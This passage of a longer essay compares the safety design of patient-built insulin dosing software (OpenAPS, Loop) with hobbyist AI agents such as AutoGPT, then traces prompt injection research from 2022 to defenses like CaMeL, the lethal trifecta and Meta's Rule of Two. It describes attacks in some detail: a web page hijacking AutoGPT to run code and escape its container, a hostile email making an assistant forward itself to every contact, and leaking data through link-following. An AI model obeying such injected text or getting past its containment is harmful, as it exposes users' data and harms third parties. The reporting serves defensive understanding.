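Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop, an iPhone app. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* that it first worked with older Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured radio commands. A small device called a RileyLink passed the phone's commands to the pump. Patients could control their own pumps only because of this security weakness, which a stranger nearby could in principle have used too.

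Researchers had already tested automated dosing in supervised trials, including one with children and adolescents in 2010, and companies were working on products. But patients were the first to have a system for everyday life at home. The American Diabetes Association states that open-source systems were available for years before commercial ones. Patients were lead users in von Hippel's sense, and they could start without waiting for a market or a regulator.

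### How the software adjusts the pump

OpenAPS runs on a small computer outside the pump and repeats the same steps about every five minutes:

1. It reads the latest glucose value from the monitor and the recent doses from the pump.
2. It calculates how much of that insulin is still active in the body, a quantity called insulin on board.
3. It predicts where glucose will settle.
4. If the prediction is off target, it usually sends the pump a temporary basal rate lasting 30 minutes, then checks that the pump has applied it.

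The basic prediction is one line of arithmetic:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)

Insulin sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose glucose is 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) and rising, 1.5 units are still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The active insulin should lower glucose by 60, to 120. If the target is 100, the patient needs another half unit. Delivering it within 30 minutes means raising the basal rate by 1 unit an hour, say from 0.8 to 1.8.

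This is the same calculation that patients and their pumps already used, so a patient can check it by hand. Loop's prediction also includes the expected effect of meals the user has entered and two corrections based on recent readings. In its most common form, Loop also acts by changing the basal rate. Users of both systems normally still enter their meals and give the boluses for them.

### Limiting a wrong decision

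A sensor can give a wrong reading when someone lies on it, the radio link can drop, and the software can have bugs. The original OpenAPS design limits the damage from any of these failures without needing to detect which one occurred.

The first limit is that the software cannot give boluses. Pumps restrict the size of a bolus but generally not how often boluses can be given, so a bug that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal dose. Repeating a temporary basal command leaves the rate unchanged and only makes it last a little longer.

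The second is a ceiling on the rate, which the software sets to the lowest of three numbers: the maximum set on the pump, three times the highest basal rate in the patient's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment. If the patient in the example has a pump maximum of 4 units an hour and a highest scheduled rate of 1, the three numbers are 4, 3 and 3.2, so the ceiling is 3. The pump also ignores any command above its own maximum, so that limit holds even if the software is badly wrong. Half an hour at the ceiling delivers 1.1 units more than scheduled, enough to lower glucose by 44 mg/dL. A patient who needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate could offset that by eating 11 grams of sugar.

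Commands also expire, so if the computer crashes or moves out of range, the temporary rate ends within about half an hour and the pump returns to the basal rates that the patient had programmed with a doctor's advice. This is ordinary pump treatment, which is imperfect but familiar. OpenAPS also falls back to the programmed rates when readings are missing or contradictory. It chooses each temporary rate so that following it with the programmed rates should be safe even if no further command arrives.

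The OpenAPS designers argued that a patient could always prevent harm from the worst malfunction by eating, but this is less convincing when the patient is asleep. If a sensor keeps reading falsely high, the software may keep renewing the maximum rate. In the example, three hours at that rate would deliver 6.6 extra units, enough in principle to lower glucose by 264 mg/dL. Another setting therefore limits how much extra insulin the software can have active at once. The default is zero, so until the user raises it, the software can cut insulin when glucose is heading too low but cannot add extra insulin when glucose is high.

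On May 17, 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorized diabetes devices after learning of an overdose that followed repeated false high readings (Mulero, 2019, *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks*). A patient had connected an unauthorized glucose monitoring system to an unauthorized dosing system, which gave so much insulin that the patient needed medical treatment (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019, *FDA Safety Communication*). It was unclear whether the monitor had sent wrong values or the dosing software had misread them.

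We can't tell from one case how often such overdoses happen. The FDA objected more broadly that patients were combining devices nobody had properly tested together and might not understand the risks. JDRF, a diabetes research charity, called the warning "not unexpected" and pointed out that most people with type 1 diabetes miss their glucose goals anyway, so ordinary treatment was also dangerous.

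The developers later relaxed their first rule. A newer version of the algorithm can give very small boluses after meals, but it first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to offset them if the meal digests more slowly than expected. It also checks the pump's history and reservoir level to make sure no unrecorded dose is under way. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin the patient appears to need, so two computers acting at once by mistake would give no more than two-thirds. AndroidAPS, an Android app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm, also restricts beginners. Its manual, *Key AAPS features*, lists fixed ceilings on the temporary rate of 2 units an hour for children, 5 for teenagers and 10 for adults. Users have to reach the ninth in a series of objectives before they can turn on the small boluses.

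### What the studies found

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial called CREATE, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 44 people to AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and glucose monitor without automated dosing. The participants included 48 children aged 7 to 15. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over 24 weeks, this share rose from 61.2 to 71.2 percent with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 percent in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

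Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia (glucose so low that a person needs help) or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. But the trial was too small to rule out rare cases. Even if 6.6 percent of users had such an event within 24 weeks, a group of 44 would have no cases about one time in 20. Participants also knew which treatment they had, and Dana Lewis, a co-author, co-founded OpenAPS.

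CREATE compared automated dosing with manual dosing, so it did not test whether the patients' software was as good as a company's. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, using the records of young people in British Columbia. They found similar glucose control with open-source systems and a commercial one from Tandem. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, discuss a second randomized trial of AndroidAPS, in which 20 adults also did about as well as users of commercial systems.

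In the main study of Loop, Lum and colleagues followed 558 new users in the United States for six months, without a control group. Average time in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Severe hypoglycemia fell from 181 to 18.7 events per 100 person-years, but the two rates are not really comparable. The first relies on what people remembered from the three months before they joined, whereas the second counts events that they reported in weekly surveys and the researchers then confirmed. Some people may also have started Loop because of a bad few months and would have improved anyway. The researchers attributed only one of the 51 events during the study to Loop.

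More than a third of the 799 people who enrolled contributed incomplete data or none to these results. Lum and colleagues excluded 241, nearly all for sending little or no data. Another 77 stopped sending data within six months. Fifteen of them said they had given up Loop, and nobody knows what happened to the other 62. Anyone who abandoned the system after a frightening night would probably be in one of these two groups.

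The participants were also unusual. Most had good glucose control before they started, and 70 percent of those who gave their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. Results from people who sought out a difficult project and could afford the equipment may not hold for patients in general.

### From Loop to a cleared product

Howard Look, whose child has type 1 diabetes, founded the nonprofit Tidepool in 2013 to make software for managing the disease. In 2018 Tidepool set out to turn Loop into a product that doctors could prescribe, and it absorbed both people and code from the volunteer project. It hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, MedTech Dive reports. Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool also brought the volunteers' source code into its own quality management system. When the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023, Tidepool publicly thanked Racklyeft,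 Schwamb and others by name.

Tidepool also collected reports of what had gone wrong for the volunteers. A draft test plan, Core Human Factors' *Human Factors Validation study for Tidepool Loop Mobile Application* (2020), describes how Tidepool staff searched a month of posts in a Facebook group for Loop users, a user survey, and about 15 months of bug reports. They found 57 types of problem and used them to design protections. One user had entered 0.8 instead of 8.0 as the grams of carbohydrate covered by a unit of insulin, which makes the calculated meal dose ten times too large. Others entered the same meal twice. Some had set the maximum basal rate very high so that they wouldn't have to give boluses, and their glucose fell too low after a miscounted meal or a lost connection. A company testing only its own prototype could easily have missed that last problem, because it arises when people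 raise a safety limit they find inconvenient.

The evidence for clearance also came from volunteers. The FDA's summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, relies on the observational study of homemade Loop. Its main analysis covered 175 participants aged six or older who used approved types of insulin and kept their settings within Tidepool's proposed limits at least 90 percent of the time. Their time in range rose from 62 to 70 percent. They had 42.3 severe hypoglycemia events per 100 person-years. That was more than twice the rate Lum and colleagues reported for their 558 users, but far below the 192 the 175 participants recalled from before.

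DEKA, an established engineering company, then rewrote Tidepool Loop in another programming language and built it directly into a pump. To show that the two versions behaved alike, DEKA ran about a million simulated days on both. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, results matched in 99.76 percent of cases, and rounding differences explained the rest. The FDA cleared DEKA Loop in 2024 but planned to order a study of it in use, because the original evidence left doubts about its safety in a wider population.

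None of this shows that the large pump companies learned from patients. *The First Regulatory Clearance of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* (Braune, Hussain and Lal, 2023) notes that commercial dosing algorithms are trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check them for borrowed ideas. The volunteers' project depended in one respect on a company, Tandem. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) explains that Tidepool could use a simpler route to clearance only because the FDA had already authorized Tandem's similar product, Control-IQ.

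### Builders who bore the risk

At first, the co-founders of OpenAPS were its only users. *Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* reports that later users each had to build their own system and run it at their own risk. This may be why the design was so careful, since a programmer who sleeps attached to the pump has a strong reason to ask what happens when the radio fails. The cautious defaults fit this explanation, as does the developers' decision to allow automatic boluses only later and with extra checks.

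But people with diabetes also handle insulin every day and know what an overdose can do, so their expertise might explain the careful design just as well. Bearing the risk also did not make everyone cautious, since some users raised their maximum basal rate. In the Loop study, 236 of the 558 participants were under 14, and a parent must have chosen the risk for many of them.

The largest difference between the artificial pancreas and AI agents is who gets hurt. A dosing error mainly harms the person wearing the pump, although a driver who passes out could injure others. An agent's errors can easily harm people who never agreed to its use. Dosing errors are also much easier to contain, because nearly all the danger comes from the amount of insulin. The designers could cap that amount, and a patient who is awake can offset a moderate overdose with sugar. An agent with broad permissions has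 no single quantity to cap, and some of its errors can't be undone, such as sending a private letter to a stranger.

The volunteers' prototype also had to pass regulatory review to become a product. Before clearing Tidepool Loop, the FDA reviewed a hazard analysis and a test with 51 representative users, and it required training for all users. The process took 767 days. In the United States, labs can release agent frameworks without a similar review by any agency. The review also meant a longer wait for patients who could not build Loop themselves. When Tidepool Loop was cleared, no pump on the market was authorized to work with it, and when the FDA cleared DEKA's version more than a year later, Tidepool had not begun distributing the app.

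## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: the first public wave of agents in 2023

The first hobbyist agents to attract a mass following appeared in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. On March 28, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a prototype that became BabyAGI. On March 30, Toran Bruce Richards, who had founded a software company in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT (later spelled AutoGPT).

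Both men were lead users. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* reports that Nakajima wanted to automate some of his research as an investor, and that Richards wanted a daily email of AI news. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, adds that Nakajima was new to GitHub and was surprised when other developers started running his code. BabyAGI had only 105 lines of code. AutoGPT was larger and more popular, with over 100,000 GitHub stars by April 21, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use.

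### One run of the loop

In early 2023, most people used GPT-4 by typing a request, reading the answer and typing another request. The two projects had GPT-4 write the next request itself. Suppose a user gives BabyAGI a web search tool and the goal of comparing waterproof shoes:

1. The framework takes the first task from its list, say "find the leading brands", and sends it to GPT-4 with the goal and any relevant earlier results.
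2. GPT-4 replies with a tool call for a web search. The framework runs the search, and GPT-4 summarizes the results.
3. The framework stores the summary in a database that can look up passages by meaning. This database is the agent's memory, because GPT-4 retains nothing between calls.
4. The framework sends GPT-4 the goal, the new result and the remaining tasks, and requests further tasks. GPT-4 might add "find reviews of each brand".
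5. GPT-4 puts the whole list in order of priority, and the framework returns to step 1 with the task at the top.

The script was an infinite loop, meant to run until the user stopped it.

Nakajima's original version had no tools. At step 2, GPT-4 wrote a result as though it had done the task, and the framework stored that text for use in later tasks. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, which makes software for linking prompts together, describes an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". Other developers, including the LangChain team, soon released versions that could act on the internet.

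AutoGPT had tools from the start. Weng (2023) reprinted its standing instructions in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, a survey of agent designs. The instructions listed 20 commands, including ones to delete files, run Python code, post on Twitter and start more agents. They told the model that its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files. They also told it to make every decision without the user's help.

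By default, however, AutoGPT waited for the user's approval before each action. Users could turn off this approval step with "continuous mode", which the developers called "potentially dangerous" and did not recommend.

### What users ran into

The agents of spring 2023 often failed at simple tasks. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company about an agent that was supposed to research the market for waterproof shoes but drifted into researching shoelaces. Omar also found that agents repeated work because they did not recognize that they had already done it. In June, Weng linked such problems to the limited amount of text a model could take in at once and its difficulty changing plans after an unexpected error. Models also formatted commands incorrectly, and much of AutoGPT's code existed only to interpret their replies.

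An agent stuck in a loop also cost money, since OpenAI charged for every call. AutoGPT's developers reported that a full day of development could easily cost $20, and they urged users to set spending limits on their OpenAI accounts. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had led the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. Spending limits are a containment technique, but OpenAI already provided them, and the hobbyists contributed by explaining why users needed them.

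Users could easily see most of these failures, which mainly affected the users themselves. As von Hippel's theory would predict, they made some progress on fixes. These included AutoGPT's approval step and the functions that developers who extended BabyAGI added to moderate its output.

The projects offered less protection to anyone else an agent might harm. AutoGPT's disclaimer protected its volunteer developers but not third parties, by making users accept all risks and cover the developers' legal costs if someone made a claim over their use of it.

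Some users gave their agents harmful goals. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up a copy of AutoGPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but accomplished nothing. A commenter on the blog post *On AutoGPT* sensibly concluded that an AI might try to harm people because somebody tells it to. ChaosGPT is evidence that people will give such instructions, but it provided almost no information about what a capable agent could do.

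### A web page that could run code

The security firm Positive Security reported the most serious findings in *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), which describes a week of testing that June. When AutoGPT summarized a web page the researchers controlled, hidden text on the page could lead it to write and run a program they chose. Independent developers had named this kind of attack prompt injection in 2022. After about a day of refinement, the attack worked more than 90 percent of the time.

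The researchers then tested each protection that stood between the hostile page and the user's computer:

| Protection | Weakness found in June 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| User approval of each action | Users could approve several actions in advance, and text from the model could alter the appearance of the screen they relied on | Developers fixed the display flaw; advance approval remained risky |
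| Container around the whole agent | In one common setup, code inside could change the file that defined the container's own limits | Fixed |
| Separate container for programs the agent wrote | A new feature could save files outside its permitted folder | Fixed |
| List of permitted shell commands (off by default) | Shell commands can take too many forms for a simple filter | No easy fix |

Both container flaws took effect only when the user restarted AutoGPT. The first also required a setup that differed from the official instructions, although the file needed for that setup came with the code. Both flaws still have high severity ratings in the public vulnerability records, with scores of 8.1 out of 10 for the first (OSV, *CVE-2023-37273*, 2023) and 7.5 for the second (OSV, *CVE-2023-37274*, 2023).

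Positive Security reported its first findings on June 14. Five days later, the volunteers released two new versions containing the file-saving flaw, which the firm reported on June 20 and the volunteers fixed the next day. They had released all the straightforward fixes by June 28. Two weeks was quick for a project with more than 300 contributors and no established security process. The developers had opened a channel for discussing such reports only on June 20. But the new file-saving flaw supports Anderson's warning about projects that add features quickly.

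None of the fixes addressed the prompt injection itself, and Positive Security knew of no reliable solution. AutoGPT worked by using the result of one action to choose the next, so its developers could not simply keep web text from influencing the model's decisions.

AutoGPT's ordinary users had not reported these flaws, which the firm found by looking for them. The open code still helped, as it had with Heartbleed, because the researchers could read it and identify the exact cause of each flaw.

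### What OpenAI did with the lessons

Weng worked at OpenAI when she published her survey in June 2023. She named AutoGPT and BabyAGI among several "inspiring examples" and noted AutoGPT's reliability problems, so at least one person at a frontier lab had studied AutoGPT closely within three months of its release. However, she published the survey on a personal blog and did not announce any change to an OpenAI product in it.

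In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed seven practices for making agents safer, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper has 63 references and mentions neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI. But several of its recommendations correspond to problems that users of the two projects had run into that spring.

| Lesson | Evidence in OpenAI's paper | Grade |
|---|---|---|
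| Ask the user before risky actions | Describes this as a standard precaution and cites legal scholars | Similar only |
| Stop agents that run too long unsupervised | Recommends time-outs until a person reviews the agent | Similar only |
| Let the user shut the agent down at any time | Extends this to any further agents it has started | Similar only |
| Test each part of a task separately | Describes how an outside developer tested an agent for fixing cloud-computing problems | Credited, to a different project |
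| Text from outside can hijack an agent | Cites the independent developer Simon Willison and an academic team led by Kai Greshake | Credited, to other outsiders |

The first three resemblances are weak evidence, since approvals, time-outs and an off switch are obvious precautions. The loop also had an earlier source in ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both Weng and the OpenAI paper cite ReAct.

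Shavit and colleagues went further than AutoGPT's developers had on approvals. They warned that users who have to approve many actions will do so too quickly to think about each one, and that users need enough context to understand what they are approving. Positive Security had demonstrated the problem of insufficient context six months earlier, but the paper does not cite its work.

The paper also states that none of its practices covers how to prevent attackers from hijacking an agent, which it predicts will be a significant challenge. It mentions sandboxes only briefly, noting that they might not contain a highly capable agent. AutoGPT's containers had failed for more ordinary reasons, such as a file with the wrong permissions. So OpenAI's recommendations that year did not include the most specific technical lesson of the 2023 projects.

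Labs took longer to release general agents. By the end of 2023, OpenAI offered developers the Assistants API, a service that connected its models to tools. In October 2024, 19 months after AutoGPT, Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, 22 months after AutoGPT. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey published that February, described agents as only then moving from research prototypes to products. It also found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety, which makes it hard to trace where any safeguard came from.

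### A warning, or a weak model?

In April 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, predicted in *On AutoGPT* that public tinkering would quickly reveal which tasks were hard for the model itself and which only needed better software around it. If AutoGPT failed mostly because of the model's limitations, its failures were a poor guide to the dangers of later agents.

There is good reason to think that many of them were. Shavit and colleagues point out that rare errors add up over a long series of actions. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent cannot recover from a failed step, the chance of completing n steps is

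p^n

An agent with a 95 percent success rate per step completes a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it completes the task 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 98 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative because real agents can sometimes recover from errors, but higher reliability per step can make a nearly useless agent dependable without any change in the loop.

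Forecasters at the time often underestimated how quickly agents would improve. *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out* (Rickard) compared the excitement over AutoGPT to the overconfident predictions about self-driving cars. As late as October 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quoted Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, who thought agents that could work like an employee or an intern were about ten years away. Five months later, *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Karpathy's own agents had run 700 experiments in two days. That work is narrower than an employee's job, but an agent that drifted off task from shoes to shoelaces could not have done it.

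The security failures are different, because a better model does not fix a badly configured container. A weak model may even have given some protection. Positive Security easily got GPT-4 to attempt the attack but had trouble getting it to copy the hostile code without mistakes. GPT-4 also sometimes refused to run unknown code, but only when the code used a method widely known to be unsafe. A model that follows instructions more accurately could also follow a hijacker's instructions more accurately, unless its developers have trained it to resist them.

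The 2023 projects gave early warning mostly of problems that users were not complaining about. The loops and lost goals that users noticed became less important as models improved. Injection and faulty containment remained relevant, but most of the credit for those warnings belongs to security researchers. Greshake's team had described injection through outside text in February 2023, before either project existed. AutoGPT contributed a popular agent with real tools on which anyone could test the danger.

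### What became of the projects

At a 2023 conference, covered by AI Engineer's *The Future of Work* (2023), AutoGPT's developers discussed prompt injection and their attempts to test agents automatically, which still gave noisy results. The project also ran a public leaderboard where other people's agents could compete. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for a new framework.

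By 2026 AutoGPT was a platform for building automated workflows, with about 184,000 stars and 818 contributors, according to Beam for AI's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. A January release added human review for individual steps that require approval (AutoGPT, 2026), whereas the 2023 program had paused before every action. In April the developers added paid subscriptions. VIPS's *AutoGPT* lists the platform's license as PolyForm Shield, which lets people read and modify the code but not use it in a competing product. A frontier lab that wanted AutoGPT's current safeguards in a rival agent would have to write its own code.

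## Prompt injection: from independent developers to lab design rules

Independent developers, a small security company and university researchers described prompt injection in 2022 and early 2023. In 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a design for limiting it that credits one of those developers, Simon Willison. These credits make the route from outsider to lab unusually easy to trace. But this work began before AutoGPT existed, and hardly anyone involved ran an agent project.

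### Private and public disclosure in 2022

In 2022, developers built products on OpenAI's GPT-3 model by joining their own instructions to each customer's text. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of text that overrode such instructions. In one, Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence said to ignore the request and write something else, and GPT-3 did so. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

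Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs. OpenAI already offered one model that took instructions and input separately, and prompt injection still worked on it.

Preamble, an AI security company, had found the problem earlier. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) states that the company told OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* explains that the company kept the attack private because it was so simple and effective. Preamble published its report on September 22, 11 days after Goodside's posts. In a comment on Schneier on Security (2022), the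 researcher Jon Cefalu wrote that it did so because the problem was in the news and people had started using the attack. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events. The May date comes from Preamble itself, although its statement reproduces the first email to OpenAI.

According to Preamble, OpenAI had known about the flaw for 131 days when Goodside posted about it in September. Someone who read only the public posts would have credited Goodside with the discovery and assumed that OpenAI learned of it that month.

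Private disclosure normally gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, but nobody had a fix for prompt injection. The developers who decided what to connect to GPT-3 were best placed to limit the damage, and Preamble's report did not reach them. Goodside's and Willison's posts did, but they also reached people who wanted to try the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* describes how Twitter users hijacked a company's GPT-3 bot on September 15 and made it post any phrase they liked.

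That bot could only write tweets, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. Publishing the attack would have been much riskier if thousands of people had already connected GPT-3 to their email.

### A hostile email

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person using the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks delivered through material such as emails and web pages, and called these attacks indirect prompt injection. The team came from a German university, a research center and a security company.

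In one test, they built an email assistant from OpenAI's models. It could read and send mail and look up addresses, but all of its tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content. A hostile email led the assistant to read the user's address book and forward the email to everyone in it. If the recipients had similar assistants, the message could keep spreading. In another test, the assistant saved the hostile instructions in its long-term memory, so they took effect again in a later session.

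Greshake and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding text in a web page it was reading. The chatbot followed instructions from the page that its filters blocked when a user typed them directly.

An email assistant is a useful example for comparing the defenses that followed. Suppose a user asks it to summarize the day's messages, and one from a stranger contains instructions to find and forward the user's password-reset emails. If a single model both reads the mail and controls sending, only the model's judgment can prevent the theft.

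### Separating the reader from the actor

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, began by saying how much he wanted such an assistant for himself, which makes him a lead user in von Hippel's sense. The usual defense was an approval step like AutoGPT's. Willison expected users to click through it without thinking, a problem that OpenAI's researchers also raised later that year. On April 25, 2023, he proposed dividing the work between two models, with ordinary software, called the controller, between them:

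1. The user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model, which can use tools but reads only trusted text, tells the controller to fetch it.
2. The controller stores the email under a label, say VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email itself to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
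4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model, still without having seen it, tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The stranger's instructions reach only the quarantined model, which cannot search the inbox or send anything. That model could still write a deceptive summary, such as one that persuades the user to paste private text into a website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

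Google DeepMind's paper on a system called CaMeL identified a further flaw. Willison (2025) admitted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had missed it. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without ever seeing the address. The attacker has changed a piece of data that the plan uses, but not the plan itself.

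CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. An address taken from the notes inherits their "untrusted" tag. Before sending any email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow mail to known contacts but require it to ask the user about anyone else. Ordinary code makes this check, so persuasive wording in a message cannot create an exception.

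Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, the user again faces constant requests for approval. According to the DeepMind paper, CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

The DeepMind team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. In 2025 the team reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two injections were counted as successful in that evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, a case the team had excluded from CaMeL's goals. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

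Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it made the agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The gap may be overstated, because researchers proposing a rival have less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that usefulness collapsed when CaMeL's policies were on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so separating CaMeL's two models was not enough protection in that test.

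*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied the design to teams of agents. Protecting each agent individually again substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, but extending the protection across the team usually reduced it only a little further.

Writing the plan in advance is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add new actions, but could mislead the agent about which branch to take. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could get it to click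 through to a hostile site.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's next influential idea was much simpler. On June 16, 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

In the email example, one tool supplies all three: the inbox is the private data, the stranger's message is the untrusted content, and sending mail is the way to get data out. An agent can also leak data through a web request, link or image by writing the stolen text into the URL.

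Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The labs were therefore fixing individual products years before any of them published a general rule. But a vendor cannot do this for people who combine tools from different sources, as users of hobbyist agents often do. Willison advised them to avoid having all three capabilities at once.

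### Meta's Rule of Two

On October 31, 2025, 137 days later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a file) or communicate externally

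Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule doesn't restrict the other seven possible combinations.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The table below lists Meta's ways of removing each property, but each has drawbacks and gaps.

| Property removed | How | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
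|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new | A friend forwards a hostile message |
| B, private data | The assistant works in a test environment without the real inbox | Nearly everything an email assistant is for | It sends unwanted mail to strangers |
| C, changes and communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or the user checks each draft | Some speed and attention | The user approves a bad draft |

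Removing C usually has the fewest drawbacks, as Willison has also argued, but checking drafts is not foolproof. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that a hijacked assistant could encode private data in a reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user would miss. Reviewing drafts is also fairly easy at a desk but much harder through a voice assistant.

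It is also difficult to block every route by which stolen data can leave. Anthropic allowed its Claude chatbot to open only certain web addresses, so that an attacker couldn't make it create a new address containing stolen data. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this with a website whose links Claude could follow one letter at a time, spelling out the user's name. Anthropic closed the gap and said its own staff had already found it. Since Anthropic had not published the finding, outsiders could not check who found it first.

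### Where the rule came from

Meta's article cites two inspirations, Willison's trifecta and the Rule of 2 from Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. Chromium's security team introduced the rule in 2019. Under the rule, as Willison recorded in *Chromium Docs* (2025), programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In August 2025, two months after Willison published the trifecta, somebody pointed out to him that the two were similar.

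Meta took its rule's name and "no more than two" form from a company's browser rule, and two of the rule's three properties closely match the trifecta. The third goes further by including "changing state". The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hostile email could also lead an assistant to delete the inbox. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion because it brought such attacks under the rule.

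But Willison soon found a fault in Meta's diagram, which labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state "safe". He objected that such an agent could do harm even without access to private data. One of the rule's authors agreed, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author explained that the rule was a minimum requirement for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, and that B covered access to any sensitive system, whether or not it held private data. An agent without B could therefore change only things that did not matter to its user's security.

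That answer protects the user better than it protects other people. An agent with no access to the user's accounts could still read a hostile web page and then send abuse to strangers. Meta's article lists spam and agents' own mistakes among the dangers the rule does not address.

### What OpenAI credited in 2026

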